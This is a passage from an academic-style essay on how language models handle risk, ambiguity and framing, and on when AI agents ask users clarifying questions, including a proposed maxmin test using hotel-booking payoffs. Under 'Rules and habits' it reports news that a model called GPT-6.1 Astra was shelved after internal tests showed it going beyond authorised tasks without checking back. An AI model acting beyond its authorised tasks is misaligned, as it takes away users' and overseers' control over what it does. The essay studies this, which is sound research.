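Wording can have much larger effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between saving a third of something for certain and a gamble that would save all of it or none. They described the same outcomes either as gains ("200 people are saved") or as losses ("400 people will die"). With no further information, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

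Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, choosing the safe option in 84 per cent of runs with gain wording and 5 per cent with loss wording. In half of these runs, the gamble's chance of success was ambiguous, given only as 10 to 50 per cent. The overall figures imply that the model chose the safe option in at least 68 per cent of the ambiguous runs with gain wording and at most 10 per cent of those with loss wording. A maxmin agent that counts units saved would compare a sure 200 with a worst-case expected value of 60 (10 per cent of 600) and choose the safe option under both wordings.

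Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards of extra information. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that the models were disregarding the wording, since most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. The language of the prompt can also affect the results. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini imitated survey respondents' attitudes to risk less accurately in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

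There is also some evidence that a single probability describes models' choices well enough. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of succeeding at a task and decided whether to accept a contract for it. They mostly accepted when their estimate was above some threshold, as an agent with one prior would. But a maxmin agent that reported the lowest probability in its range would do the same, and a model asked for one number cannot report a range.

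Several models prefer known odds in simple urn questions, but this is weak evidence that they follow the maxmin rule. None of these experiments tests certainty-independence under ambiguity, and the framing results suggest that some models have no stable attitude toward ambiguity that a rule could describe.

### Asking the user

When a model is unsure what a user wants, it can ask her, an option it doesn't have when it is unsure what an urn contains. Researchers have studied whether assistants do ask when an instruction leaves something out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. Agents in the second group recognise that they don't know what the user wants but still don't defer to her. The scheme has no separate category for refusing,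 so it doesn't fully match the choice between acting, stopping and asking.

Without special training, models often don't ask clarifying questions at the right times. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models tend to commit to one interpretation and give a confident wrong answer. Prompting them to ask didn't solve the problem, because they then asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

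A high rate of asking about vague instructions can be misleading, because the agent may also ask needless questions about clear ones. On an equal mix of vague and clear instructions, an agent that always asked would be right only half the time. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to ask for clarification, does so for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it decides correctly whether to ask for 83.95 per cent of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods ask about vague instructions at similar rates but differ substantially in this overall accuracy, so some must ask more needless questions than others.

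Models also err in different directions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and lets agents question a simulated user. Among trials in which the agent asked something, a language model judge found excessive questions in 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's trials and insufficient questions in 31 per cent of the Gemini models' trials. Across all models, it found insufficient questions in 26 per cent of these trials, and in 48 per cent of those where the task failed. This is consistent with poor questions causing failures, though harder tasks might produce both.

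The benefit of asking depends on what is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 points when the context is unclear. Clarification would do little to stop agents from violating constraints. More questions don't always help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers added irrelevant material.

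These studies mostly compare an agent's questions with a researcher's judgement of whether the instruction was vague, rather than with the agent's own uncertainty. Neither comparison involves ambiguity in the sense of a set of priors. The training methods don't require pessimism, and a single prior is enough for both. Li and colleagues reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and add a bonus that depends on whether the query is labelled as ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats clarification as a Bayesian update and values a question by how far it moves the agent's probabilities towards the user's true goal.

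A test based on Neth's hotel payoffs would distinguish the two. An experimenter would tell the agent that booking is worth 45 if the user would welcome it and −5 if she would not, that she answers truthfully, and that asking lowers the payoff by 3. The experimenter would then vary only what the agent knows about similar users.

| Similar users who welcomed the booking | Lowest value of acting | Lowest value of asking | Maxmin choice |
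|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 20 | 19.5 | Act |
| Between 30% and 70% | 10 | 10.5 | Ask |

An agent with one pessimistic prior might also ask in the second row, so the test needs a companion question. Suppose the hotel is already booked, and cancelling is worth 45 if she doesn't want it and −5 if she does. With the same range of 30 to 70 per cent, a maxmin agent asks before cancelling too. An agent with one prior would ask about the booking only if it thought the chance that she wants the hotel was below 40 per cent, and about the cancellation only if it thought that chance was above 60 per cent, so it can't ask in both cases. If a model asked in both cases under many wordings, but acted in both when the chance was given as exactly 50 per cent, that would be good evidence that ambiguity about her preferences makes it defer.

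### Rules and habits

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled Astra's planned October release after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. This shows that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more cautious, but it doesn't test a maxmin rule, since nobody has suggested the model follows one.

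Training can push a model towards asking or away from it. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly why larger models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. If so, the models' aversion to urns with unknown contents would be an imitation of people. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes pressure away from asking. OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent at difficult tasks against keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

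Someone who wants a programmed maxmin agent to ask more often can calculate which priors to add and how they will affect each decision. With a trained model, they can change the training or the prompt, but must then test whether the new habit carries over to unfamiliar requests. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the share of rational answers to preference questions rose by only about 4 percentage points. Adding a detailed procedure for doing so brought no further improvement. Developers can also put an explicit rule outside the network, as they do when they take the minimum over an ensemble of reward models. The rule then determines the final choice, although the scores it uses still come from trained models.
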